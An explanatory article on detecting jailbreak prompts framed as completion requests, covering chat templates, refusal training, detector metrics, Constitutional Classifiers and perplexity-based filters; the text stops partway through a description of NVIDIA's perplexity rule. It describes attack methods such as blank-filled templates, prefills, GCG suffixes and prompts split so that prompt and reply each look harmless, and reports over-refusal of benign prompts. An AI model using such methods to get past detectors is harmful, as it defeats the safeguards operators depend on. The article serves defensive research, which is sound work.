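# Detecting jailbreak prompts by their format: blanks, completion requests and pre-filled context

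## How a chat model reads a prompt and how a detector scores it

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model produce material that its developer trained it to withhold. Many jailbreaks wrap a plain request in a story or a set of instructions. Others give the model an unfinished text, such as a form with empty lines or a numbered procedure with a missing step, and leave the model to complete it. A prompt that supplies part of a text and asks for the rest is called a completion request. Most completion requests are innocent, such as asking a chatbot to fill in a lease, finish a recipe or write the body of a function. A detector is a rule or classifier, separate from the model, that scores prompts or replies and flags the suspicious ones. It has to distinguish jailbreaks written as completion requests from innocent requests, which is difficult partly because of how a chat model handles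 text.

### From tokens to a conversation

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token and a rare word several. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, does only this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the user supplies a sequence and the model extends it until it produces an end-of-sequence token or fills its context window, the most text it can handle. If the user supplies the first four steps of a bread recipe, a base model will probably write the fifth without being told to.

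A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, although the user sees separate messages. A piece of code called the chat template takes the list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant), wraps each message in special tokens and joins the results into a single sequence. The system message contains the application designer's instructions. Special tokens are vocabulary entries that developers reserve for structure, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists separate ones for the start of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The model learns to treat these tokens as dividers only through training.

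Each family of models has its own markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records quite different opening and closing markers for the same role in different families. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a format with one dedicated separator token, where OpenAI's early chat format used two. The developers chose this format partly because they expected less confusion when a user's text contains headings and other markup.

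Suppose a user asks for the name of a soup. The flat sequence then holds the system message and the question, each between its own markers, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn with nothing after it. The model continues from that point, so its output takes the form of an answer. Any text already placed after the last marker becomes the beginning of the reply. Developers use this position for ordinary purposes. The test templates in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) leave a slot there for a prefill, which is opening text that the caller writes in place of the model. The slot holds a tag that opens a stretch of reasoning for arithmetic problems and is empty for coding problems.

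The designer's instructions, the user's question and any document the user pastes in therefore reach the model as one string, and the model can tell them apart only by what it has learned about the markers. However, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), summarising research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, reports that models cannot reliably use tags to distinguish privileged text from user text.

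### Refusal training

After pre-training, the first and most general stage of training, developers train a chat model further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. In the simplest version, they show the model many forbidden prompts, each paired with a refusal. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems (NIST, 2025) lists this general type of safety training, both during and after pre-training, along with adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the examples.

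Training a model to refuse changes the probabilities of its next words, so that after certain requests the opening words of a refusal become the most likely continuation. The model does not check its reply against a list of rules, and the training examples cover only a sample of the ways people can ask for something. NIST describes inputs that fall outside that sample but are still easy for the model to understand, and the model may not refuse them. In March 2025, NIST judged that current models remained highly vulnerable to attacks by their users. This vulnerability is the main reason developers add detectors.

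### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a restaurant chain has trained a cooking assistant to keep its house sauce recipe secret. A customer who types "What is in the house sauce?" makes what the chain would class as a harmful request. The request is explicit, and refusal training has very likely covered it. Another customer attempts a jailbreak by pasting in a recipe card, with the sauce's name at the top and blank lines for the ingredients, and asking the assistant to complete it. Both customers want the same information, called the payload, but the second has placed it in a template, a frame that would work equally well for other secrets.

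A third customer asks the assistant to summarise a page of restaurant reviews. Someone has hidden an instruction in one review for any AI system to recommend a rival chain, and the assistant follows it. This is a prompt injection, and the customer is, if anything, its victim rather than the attacker.

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". It defines a prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way untrusted text is joined to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. The injection is direct if the user types the text and indirect if a third party plants it in a web page or file. The categories overlap, because a user who types instructions meant to override the system message and get past a refusal is doing both.

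Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's blog post, both the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A dataset or product labelled "prompt injection" may therefore cover planted instructions, jailbreaks or both, and a detector that does well on planted instructions may not do well on jailbreaks. A detector for planted instructions can treat any command inside a retrieved web page as suspicious. That cue doesn't help detect completion requests, because they come from the user, who is entitled to give commands.

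### What a detector takes as its input

Researchers often use the word guardrail for a detector together with the action it triggers. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, treat it as a checkpoint outside the model and write down what an attacker must achieve when the checkpoint examines prompts:

$$\text{Assess}(GR, P) = \text{allow} \;\wedge\; \text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}$$

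Here $P$ is the prompt, $GR$ the guardrail, $R$ the model's reply and $G$ the harmful goal. The attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows the prompt and the reply meets the goal. The model can still refuse a prompt that the guardrail allows, so Wang and colleagues separately measure the share of attacks that pass the guardrail and the share that end in a harmful reply. Studies that report only the second share provide less information about the guardrail than they may appear to, because a cautious model will keep that share low even behind a poor guardrail.

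Scoring methods differ mainly in how much computation they take and how flexible they are. A rule looks for a fixed pattern, such as a run of underscores or a listed phrase. It takes almost no computation and anyone can see why it flagged a prompt, but it misses wording its author did not foresee, and a rule that matches underscores will flag a lease with blanks as well as a jailbreak. A statistical detector measures properties of the text, while a trained classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of properties go with attacks. Both handle unfamiliar wording better than a rule does, but they need plenty of good examples. Another language model can also judge the prompt and give a written reason, but this takes the most computation.

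Any of these methods can be applied to the prompt, the whole conversation or the reply. A detector that reads only the prompt runs before the model has generated anything, which saves time and computation, but it has to infer the purpose of a text that is still unfinished. One that reads the whole conversation can catch a request that the user has spread over several turns, but Wang and colleagues note that it is harder to build and takes more resources to run. A detector that reads the reply has an advantage with completion requests, because the reply contains the material that was missing from the prompt. It adds a delay, however, unless it runs while the model is still generating the reply. Some detectors read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, which only the model's operator or the user of an open model can access.

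A reply can also be unintelligible without its prompt. A model might fill in a lease with three blanks by answering "950, June, two months", which means nothing to a classifier that can't see the lease. Anthropic met a general form of this problem in its own products. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. In further tests of that system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks in which the prompt and the reply each looked harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, their paper, replaces the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which scores prompt and reply together. It assesses the prompt first, then reassesses the full conversation as each batch of reply tokens arrives. In their test, the exchange classifier worked without the separate reply classifier.

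In the test, people tried to break the systems for a reward. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack strategy drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. This improvement rests on small numbers, since the older system's rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The two systems also guarded different models, though the researchers argue that this matters little. Attack times also suggest that the exchange classifier is harder to break. The four strategies that defeated the older system on all eight questions took 27 hours each on average, while the only one to do so against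 the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair. A later version in the same paper screens all traffic with a small check on the model's activations and passes only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which reduced compute to 3.5% of the older system's. All this evidence concerns questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it does not separate attacks by format. It supports judging prompt and reply together in general, but how much that helps with blanks or half-finished procedures has to be inferred from how the classifier works.

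### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors return a score, a number that is higher for more suspicious prompts. Even if the score runs from 0 to 1, it may not be a probability, so a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that four in five such prompts are attacks. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every prompt that scores at or above it.

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags.
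- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate prompts that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks.
- AUC, short for "area under the curve", sums up performance over all possible thresholds.

The table below uses invented figures for a detector that scores 100 attacks and 1,000 legitimate prompts.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Legitimate prompts flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
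|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 95 | 200 | 95% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.50 | 80 | 50 | 80% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.80 | 50 | 5 | 50% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 95% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags 130 prompts, of which 80 are attacks, so precision is 80/130, or 62%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 flags 45 fewer legitimate prompts but misses 30 more attacks. The detector is the same in every row. Raising the threshold can never increase the detection rate or the false-positive rate, and it usually, but not always, improves precision.

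Precision also depends on how common attacks are. The table has one attack for every ten legitimate prompts; if attacks were rarer, precision would be lower at the same two error rates. Accuracy, the share of all prompts classified correctly, is even less informative, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 91% on this set.

The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Connecting the four rows of the table with straight lines, and extending them to the corners of the plot at (0, 0) and (1, 1), gives an AUC of about 0.94. Despite this high AUC, the detector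 catches only one attack in five when the operator allows at most one false alarm per thousand legitimate prompts.

Operators of large services do work in that region. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of each classifier they compared so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In a month-long trial on live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. They contrast this with 0.38% for the original *Constitutional Classifiers*, which was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations and so amounts to about 19 extra refusals. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% cannot be due to the exchange classifier.

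These percentages are flag rates, so they count every flagged query, whether or not it was an attack. Where attacks are rare, the flag rate is roughly an upper bound on the false-positive rate, but only for that traffic. A detector that blocks one in 2,000 ordinary conversations overall could block a much larger share of those from people who paste in forms with blank lines, if blanks raise the score and these people make up a small part of the traffic.

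## What makes a completion request adversarial

A completion request is adversarial when the user chose its form to obtain content that the developer trained the model to withhold. The form is the wording and layout that mark the prompt as a completion request, and the content is what a reader would learn from the finished text. A tenant who pastes in a lease with a blank for the deposit uses the same form as an attacker who pastes in a document with a blank for forbidden instructions.

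A detector can't observe why a user chose a particular format. A customer of the restaurant chain might paste in a partly filled-in recipe card for the secret sauce because she keeps her recipes on cards. The ingredients are still secret, so people who label prompts to train or test a detector have to rely mostly on what the completion would disclose.

### Template, payload and four kinds of prompt

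*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) represents a malicious prompt as $e \parallel p$, where $e$ is a template, called the exploit, and $p$ is the payload joined to it. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks, whose templates work with any payload, because attackers can share and reuse them. A detector that recognises the template can therefore catch payloads it has not encountered before.

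The parts of a completion request are not always so easy to separate. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a classification of prompt injections, distinguishes the request (the behaviour the attacker wants) from the payload (the words that state it). On the recipe card, the heading and the blank lines together convey the request without stating it, so a detector that extracted the payload and judged it alone would have only the name of a sauce as input. Partial procedures are even harder to separate, because the steps already written both frame the request and show what it is about.

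Form and content can vary independently, which gives four kinds of prompt.

| | Harmless content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | "How long should bread dough rise?" | A direct request for instructions that the developer trained the model to withhold |
| Completion form | A bread recipe with the rising time left blank | A text whose missing part would contain those instructions |

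Testers need both harmless and harmful prompts, each written as direct requests and as completion requests. If a test contained only harmless direct requests and harmful completion requests, a rule that flagged every blank would score perfectly. The same rule would flag a harmless bread recipe with blanks to fill in and miss every direct request for forbidden instructions.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset with the same design. Its 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies are grouped by whether the prompt is direct or adversarial and whether it is harmful or benign. The benign adversarial prompts resemble jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. The researchers built the dataset to train chat models rather than detectors, and found that models needed all four kinds of prompt to refuse harmful prompts without also refusing harmless ones. The adversarial prompts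 use role play, coded language and many other devices, so the result supports the table's design in general but does not isolate the effect of completion requests.

### The argument for format signals

The case for looking at form is short. Attackers use the completion form more often than other users do, and software can measure the difference, so the form is evidence of an attack. How strong the evidence is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a signal appears in attacks than in legitimate prompts:

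$$LR = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

Multiplying the odds of an attack by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the signal:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{signal})}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid \text{signal})} = LR \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{legitimate})}$$

For a rule that flags every prompt with the signal, the ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.50, the hypothetical detector in the previous section had a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so its ratio was 16.

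Suppose that 20% of attacks contain a blank, against 2% of legitimate prompts. A blank therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 10. If the service receives one attack per 1,000 legitimate prompts, a blank raises the odds only to 1 to 100, and about 99% of the prompts with blanks are still legitimate. The absence of a blank barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 80/98, or about 0.82.

The ratio also depends on who the users are. At a law firm using the same service, perhaps 40% of legitimate prompts contain blanks. If 20% of attack prompts there still contain them, the ratio falls to 0.5, and a blank makes an attack less likely. An operator who applied the ratio of 10 from general traffic would get both the direction and the strength of the evidence wrong.

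### Do attackers use the form more often?

Completion framing can weaken refusals. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) and *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) both attribute this to a tension between a model's tendency to continue text and its safety training.

Completion requests seem to be uncommon among actual attacks. According to *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* (2024), *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorted jailbreak prompts into three types and found that only 6.41% belonged to "attention shifting", which includes text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution and translation. Pretending, such as role play, was the most common type. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities* puts the number of prompts at 78, so 6.41% is five prompts, and at most five used text continuation. If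 those proportions held today, the completion form would be evidence of attack only on a service where fewer than about 6% of legitimate prompts used it. The sample is too small and too old to settle the matter, but it shows that the form could easily be more common in legitimate prompts than in attacks.

In a more recent count of prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, plus 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. One of their six classes, output coercion, covers any hard constraint on the reply: a required opening, a forced format or length, or a ban on refusing. This class, which is much broader than completion requests, appears in 8.4% of the benchmark templates and 11.8% of the competition ones. When the researchers corrected the labels against a sample that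 one of them had labelled by hand, the shares became 7.9% and 12.6%, with overlapping margins of error. They warn that such shares reflect what dataset makers chose to include, which may differ from what attackers do in general.

Real chat logs contain related tactics too. *WildTeaming at Scale* lists 35 tactics identified by hand in about 200 adversarial prompts from two public collections of conversations. They include supplying an opening sentence for the reply and dictating a template for the output. The prompts came only from conversations that a moderation tool flagged and that drew harmful replies from a lightly trained model. None of these three counts covers ordinary prompts, so they provide only the numerator of the likelihood ratio.

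Ordinary phrasing may make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) took 2,134 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and split each into a style pattern, such as "create a list of", and the phrase that carried the harmful intent. Of the 36 models tested, 32 complied more often with the full query than with the bare phrase. This may be partly because a bare phrase doesn't ask for anything. A user who types only "soups", for example, may get a definition rather than a list. However, the effect persisted in a separate test in which the researchers supplied their own style patterns.

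Xiao and colleagues also examined the instruction data used to train OLMo, an open family of models. The style patterns that raised compliance overlapped more with that data than the other patterns did. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless instructions that all asked for lists, or all asked for poems, and it became more vulnerable to harmful requests in the same style. A model may learn to associate a familiar form with harmless requests. If completion requests work the same way, the forms most common in ordinary instructions would help attackers most and would be the least useful for a detector to flag. This is an inference, because the experiment tested lists and poems, not blanks.

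### Can software measure the difference?

Measuring how a prompt is built, independently of its subject, is harder than counting underscores. Damianakis and Psounis tested whether software could do it. They removed the payloads from their benchmark templates and ran the remaining text through an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then grouped the templates into 33 clusters without using their labels. The clusters scored 0.36 for agreement with the labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score rose to 0.51 when they instructed the encoder to represent how each prompt was constructed instead of what it asked for.

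Much of the form can therefore be recovered from the text, but the encoder also picked up the wording habits of each benchmark. Pairs of templates that used the same techniques but came from different benchmarks shared a cluster in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. All the templates were attacks, so the test measured how well software can distinguish one kind of attack from another. Distinguishing attacks from legitimate prompts is a separate problem, which *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models* describes as challenging because many regular prompts contain similar words and sentences.

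Even an accurate measurement can go out of date. Suppose attackers learn that a service flags blanks, and the share of attacks with blanks drops from 20% to 1% while legitimate use stays at 2%. The ratio falls from 10 to 0.5, and the rule now mainly flags legitimate requests, such as forms to fill in. Piet and colleagues saw a more general decline in a detector trained on one month of data, which missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. In the LLMail-Inject competition, where attackers could adjust to live defences, 76% of templates disguised the source of a text, compared with 35% in the benchmarks, and 69% used obfuscation, compared with 5%. The competition also differed from the benchmarks in its setting and participants, so the defences may not explain the whole difference.

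The operator may benefit when attackers abandon completion framing. If the framing helps them get past refusals, the model may refuse more of what they try next. How much more depends on what other tactics they have. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports 5,688 distinct clusters of tactics in real chat logs, which suggests that they have many.

### The argument that only content matters

The opposing position is that a detector should ignore the form and judge what the completion would say. Two prompts that lead to the same text deserve the same decision, whether the user asks outright or leaves a blank. If content alone determines whether a prompt counts as an attack, the form has nothing to add once the content is known:

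$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{content}, \text{form}) = P(\text{attack} \mid \text{content})$$

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper on training OpenAI's models, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) make the closely related argument that training a model to infer intent from the prompt makes its behaviour depend on wording. (Their "safe completion" is a kind of reply and is unrelated to filling in blanks.) They gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same hazardous technical details. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering calculation and refused the one that read more like a request for instructions.

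Their alternative scores each reply during training with a reward of $r = h \times s$, where $h$ is the reply's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. If a reply clearly breaks the policy, $s = 0$, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version trained on the safety of its replies did better on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as well on plainly malicious ones.

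This is good evidence for judging the reply when there is one. It applies less well to a detector that reads only the prompt, because the detector has the form of the request but not the completion. The prompt also matters under OpenAI's policy. If a user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow. Models can also change their behaviour after minor paraphrases, according to *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which compares responses to matched versions of the same task.

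Judging prompts by their content is also harder when an attack is spread over several turns. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) collected 1,364 adversarial conversations, mostly in Italian, with an average of about three adversarial prompts each. They argue that labels based on harmful content offer little help with the early turns, when the user is steering the model but has not yet asked for anything harmful. Labels that describe the technique could in principle identify the steering earlier.

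The disagreement is therefore about whether a detector can judge the content reliably by the time it has to decide. If it can, using the form as well only adds false positives. Otherwise, the form may be worth using as a rough substitute, provided its likelihood ratio is well above 1 among the service's actual users.

### Harm and alarming words in a model's refusals

One experiment separates surface from content in a two-by-two design, although the surface feature is vocabulary rather than blanks. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refuses prompts because they are harmful or because they contain alarming words. Kwon pre-registered the test, fixing the word list and the labels before seeing any results, and put 120 prompts from public datasets in each cell. The model refused these shares:

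| | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Benign prompts | 59% | 8% |

Kwon then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of a refusal. Harm multiplied the odds by about 167 (a log-odds weight of 5.12) and alarming words by about 9 (a weight of 2.20). The figure for harm is not reliable as a precise estimate, because a refusal rate of exactly 100% corresponds to infinite odds, and the size of the weight then depends on how the software handles that case.

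The ceiling of 100% also hides any effect that alarming words might have on refusals of harmful prompts. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less readily. Alarming words made some difference, as SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful prompts with them and 59% of those without. Harm again had the larger influence, with a weight of 2.83 compared with 0.55 for alarming words.

The comparison between benign prompts is weaker than the one between harmful prompts, which all came from a single dataset. The benign prompts with alarming words all came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions written to sound dangerous, and those without came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two sets differ in more than vocabulary, so Kwon treats the gap between 59% and 8% as an upper bound on the effect of the words.

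Kwon found that alarming words did not measurably increase Qwen's refusals of harmful prompts, but raised its refusals of harmless ones by up to 51 percentage points. Kwon measured a model's own refusals, and a separate detector may weigh surface and content quite differently, but any detector that relies on blanks runs a similar risk. If it already recognised most harmful completion requests by their content, giving extra weight to blanks could mostly add flags on harmless requests, such as leases and recipes.

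## Signals in the text: blanks, completion wording, length and perplexity

The simplest way to detect a completion request is to count things in its text. The third step of this bread recipe is a blank:

```
Complete the missing step.
1. Mix the flour, yeast, salt and water.
2. Knead for ten minutes.
3. ____
4. Bake for 35 minutes.
```

A short pattern-matching rule can detect each format signal in the request, but each rule also matches text unrelated to completion.

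| Signal | A simple rule | Value here | What else the rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | Three or more underscores in a row, or words in square brackets | 1 | A dividing line in a plain-text document, or an editor's "[sic]" |
| Completion verbs | "Complete", "fill in", "finish" or "continue" | 1 | "A complete list of soups" |
| Numbered steps | Lines that begin with a number and a full stop | 4 | A numbered guest list |
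| Empty steps | Numbered lines with only spaces, dots or underscores after the number | 1 | An unused line on a sign-up sheet |

Each rule needs many variants because a form may mark its gaps with dots, empty table cells or the words "to be confirmed", and every pattern a developer adds produces new false matches. The developer also has to choose whether to count blanks or measure their density. The bread request has one blank in 24 words (counting the step numbers and the blank itself), or about four per 100 words. A 2,000-word lease with 30 blanks has more blanks but a lower density, at 1.5 per 100 words.

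Instead of writing patterns by hand, a developer can have software count every word and every short sequence of words, such as "fill in the". A common way to weight these counts is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

$$\text{weight}(t, d) = \text{tf}(t, d) \times \log \frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

Here $\text{tf}(t, d)$ is the number of times term $t$ occurs in prompt $d$, $N$ is the number of prompts in the collection, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of prompts that contain $t$. In a collection of 10,000 prompts, a word that occurs in all of them has a weight of zero. A phrase that occurs once in this prompt, and in only ten prompts overall, has a weight of log 1,000, or about 6.9. The method can miss blanks because some software strips punctuation before it counts, which turns "[tenant name]" into two ordinary words.

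### From counts to a probability

Logistic regression is a standard way to combine such features into one score. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results to a constant $b$ (the intercept) and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a detector has an intercept of −5 and three yes-or-no features, with weights of 1.2 for a blank, 0.8 for a completion verb and 0.9 for three or more numbered steps. These weights are illustrative. The bread request has all three features, so

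$$z = -5 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = -2.1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.1}} \approx 0.11$$

Each feature multiplies the odds of an attack by $e$ to the power of its weight. This multiplier is about 3.3 for the blank, 2.2 for the verb and 2.5 for the steps. Together, the three features raise the odds from 1 in 148 to about 1 in 8.

Another prompt replaces the recipe with four steps of a harmful procedure, leaves the third blank, and keeps the request to complete it. All three features have the same values, so the score is again 0.11. The detector flags both prompts at a threshold of 0.10 and neither at 0.20. Changing the weights can't separate the prompts, because the detector receives identical inputs for both.

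The weights also depend on the training prompts. If blanks were the only feature, logistic regression would give them a weight of about 2.5 when trained on the general traffic in the earlier example and about −1.0 when trained on the law firm's traffic.

Adding the prompt's words as features would let the detector distinguish the recipe from the harmful procedure. It would then use vocabulary as well as format, as most text-based detectors in the research literature do.

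### Detectors that learn from wording

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, compared several such detectors. Their data came from two public collections with a total of 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts. To add variety, they reworded prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and then swapping in synonyms. Some detectors used TF-IDF weights, and others used the encoder BERT, either unmodified or fine-tuned to recognise jailbreaks. The researchers trained and tested each combination 30 times on different random splits of the data. The table gives the averages for four combinations. "Extra trees" is a vote among many partly random decision trees.

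| Features | Classifier | AUC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 0.954 | 15.1% |
| TF-IDF | Extra trees | 0.986 | 4.2% |
| BERT without fine-tuning | Logistic regression | 0.912 | 18.9% |
| BERT with fine-tuning | BERT itself | 0.997 | 1.7% |

Weighted word counts did better than BERT without fine-tuning, so vocabulary alone distinguishes most of these jailbreaks from the other prompts. But the test may have been easier than it looks. If a prompt was in the training data and its reworded copy was in the test data, the detector was tested on something it had nearly been trained on, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers prevented this.

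Hawkins and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned BERT on types of jailbreak that were missing from its training data. They removed one type at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the removed type. The detection rate was 100% for two types in which the prompt claims special powers or access for the model, 96% for character role play and for simulated jailbreaking, and 92% for appeals to ethics. The researchers attribute the perfect results partly to similar types that remained in the training data. Appeals to ethics, which had the lowest detection rate, had no closely similar type there.

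The types were also not perfectly separated. Only a small part of the collection was labeled by type, so the researchers trained other classifiers to label the rest. These classifiers were just over 80% accurate, so some prompts of the "unseen" type probably stayed in the training data under the wrong label.

Text continuation, the category closest to completion requests, was not among the five types. Only four of the hand-labelled prompts belonged to it, too few for a test. Some of those four may be reworded copies. All 13 non-zero counts in the paper's list of types are even, as they would be if the researchers had counted each prompt together with one reworded copy.

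Another reason for caution is that a detector trained mainly on the keywords that set these jailbreaks apart could miss harmful text written with blanks to fill in. The jailbreaks tended to mention OpenAI or ethics, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that future detectors could measure how much a prompt refers to the model's developer and its rules. A recipe card with blank lines mentions neither, and a harmful text in the same format wouldn't either.

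### Rated tone and relevance

Features can also describe qualities that no pattern-matching rule captures. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built for 2-Sigma, a platform where medical students practise by interviewing simulated patients. Its definition of "jailbreak" is broader than most researchers' and includes unprofessional behaviour and attempts to derail the exercise.

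The data consisted of 2,302 student messages from 158 conversations. Two people labelled each message as a jailbreak or not. Six people rated each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction (how far it pulled the conversation off course). The researchers averaged the ratings and fine-tuned several BERT-family models to predict the averages. The best model for each quality explained between 50% and 61% of the variation in the ratings. A classifier then used the four predicted ratings to decide whether the message was a jailbreak.

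Nguyen and colleagues set aside 281 messages from 11 conversations for the final test. The most accurate classifier was a random forest, another vote among many decision trees. It detected 82% of jailbreaks with a precision of 75%, which works out at 50 of 61 jailbreaks detected and 17 of 220 legitimate messages flagged, a false-positive rate of 7.7%. The reported AUC of 0.87 is not comparable with other AUCs because it matches the value calculated from yes-or-no decisions rather than from the underlying scores. In repeated splits of the training data, the AUC was 0.97.

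When the researchers gave the random forest the human ratings instead of the predicted ones, it detected 55 of the 61 jailbreaks and flagged 14 legitimate messages. Better predictions of the ratings would therefore remove some errors but leave most of the false positives. Some labels were also doubtful, because annotators had marked ordinary clinical questions as jailbreaks.

The detector made two kinds of error that matter for completion requests. It often missed students who politely asked the system for answers they were supposed to work out themselves, because their messages were professional and medically relevant. A harmful form with blanks could be just as polite. The detector also flagged unfinished or mistyped messages, such as "Jimmy you have any kind", apparently because they resembled incoherent ones. An unfinished text can therefore raise the score even though none of the four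 features measures whether a text is finished.

No published study appears to have tested a detector specifically on blanks or completion wording, and all the detection figures in this section come from jailbreaks in general. The nearest direct evidence is about refusal training. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) trained models to refuse harmful unfinished prompts. The training worked for distinctive wording, largely failed for common wording and carried over poorly to wordings outside the training data. A classifier trained on similar examples could have the same weakness, since innocent completion requests use the same common phrases.

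### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so a detector can use it without a list of suspicious words or labelled examples of attacks. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, give the usual formula:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

The text has $n$ tokens, and $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, the same as if ten tokens were equally likely at each point.

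Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its perplexity is about 2.8. If the last token is instead gibberish with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 20. In a text of 400 tokens, the same change would raise the perplexity by only about 2%. A long stretch of fluent text can therefore hide a short stretch of nonsense.

Blanks probably do little to raise perplexity. After a few underscores, another is easy to predict, and so are the standard phrases of a lease or a recipe.

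Researchers first used perplexity to detect automatically generated attacks. The best-known method for generating them is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply. The strings usually look like random fragments of words and code, so their perplexity is very high.

### NVIDIA's two perplexity rules

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open library for adding checks to applications that use language models. Its documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, describes two rules based on perplexity. Both compute it with GPT-2-large, a 2019 OpenAI model. According to the code reference, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, the software processes the text in a sliding window. GPT-2 can take only 1,024 tokens at a time, so a long document such as a lease wouldn't fit in one pass.

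The first rule divides the length of the prompt by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79:

$$\frac{\text{length}}{\text{PPL}} > 89.79$$

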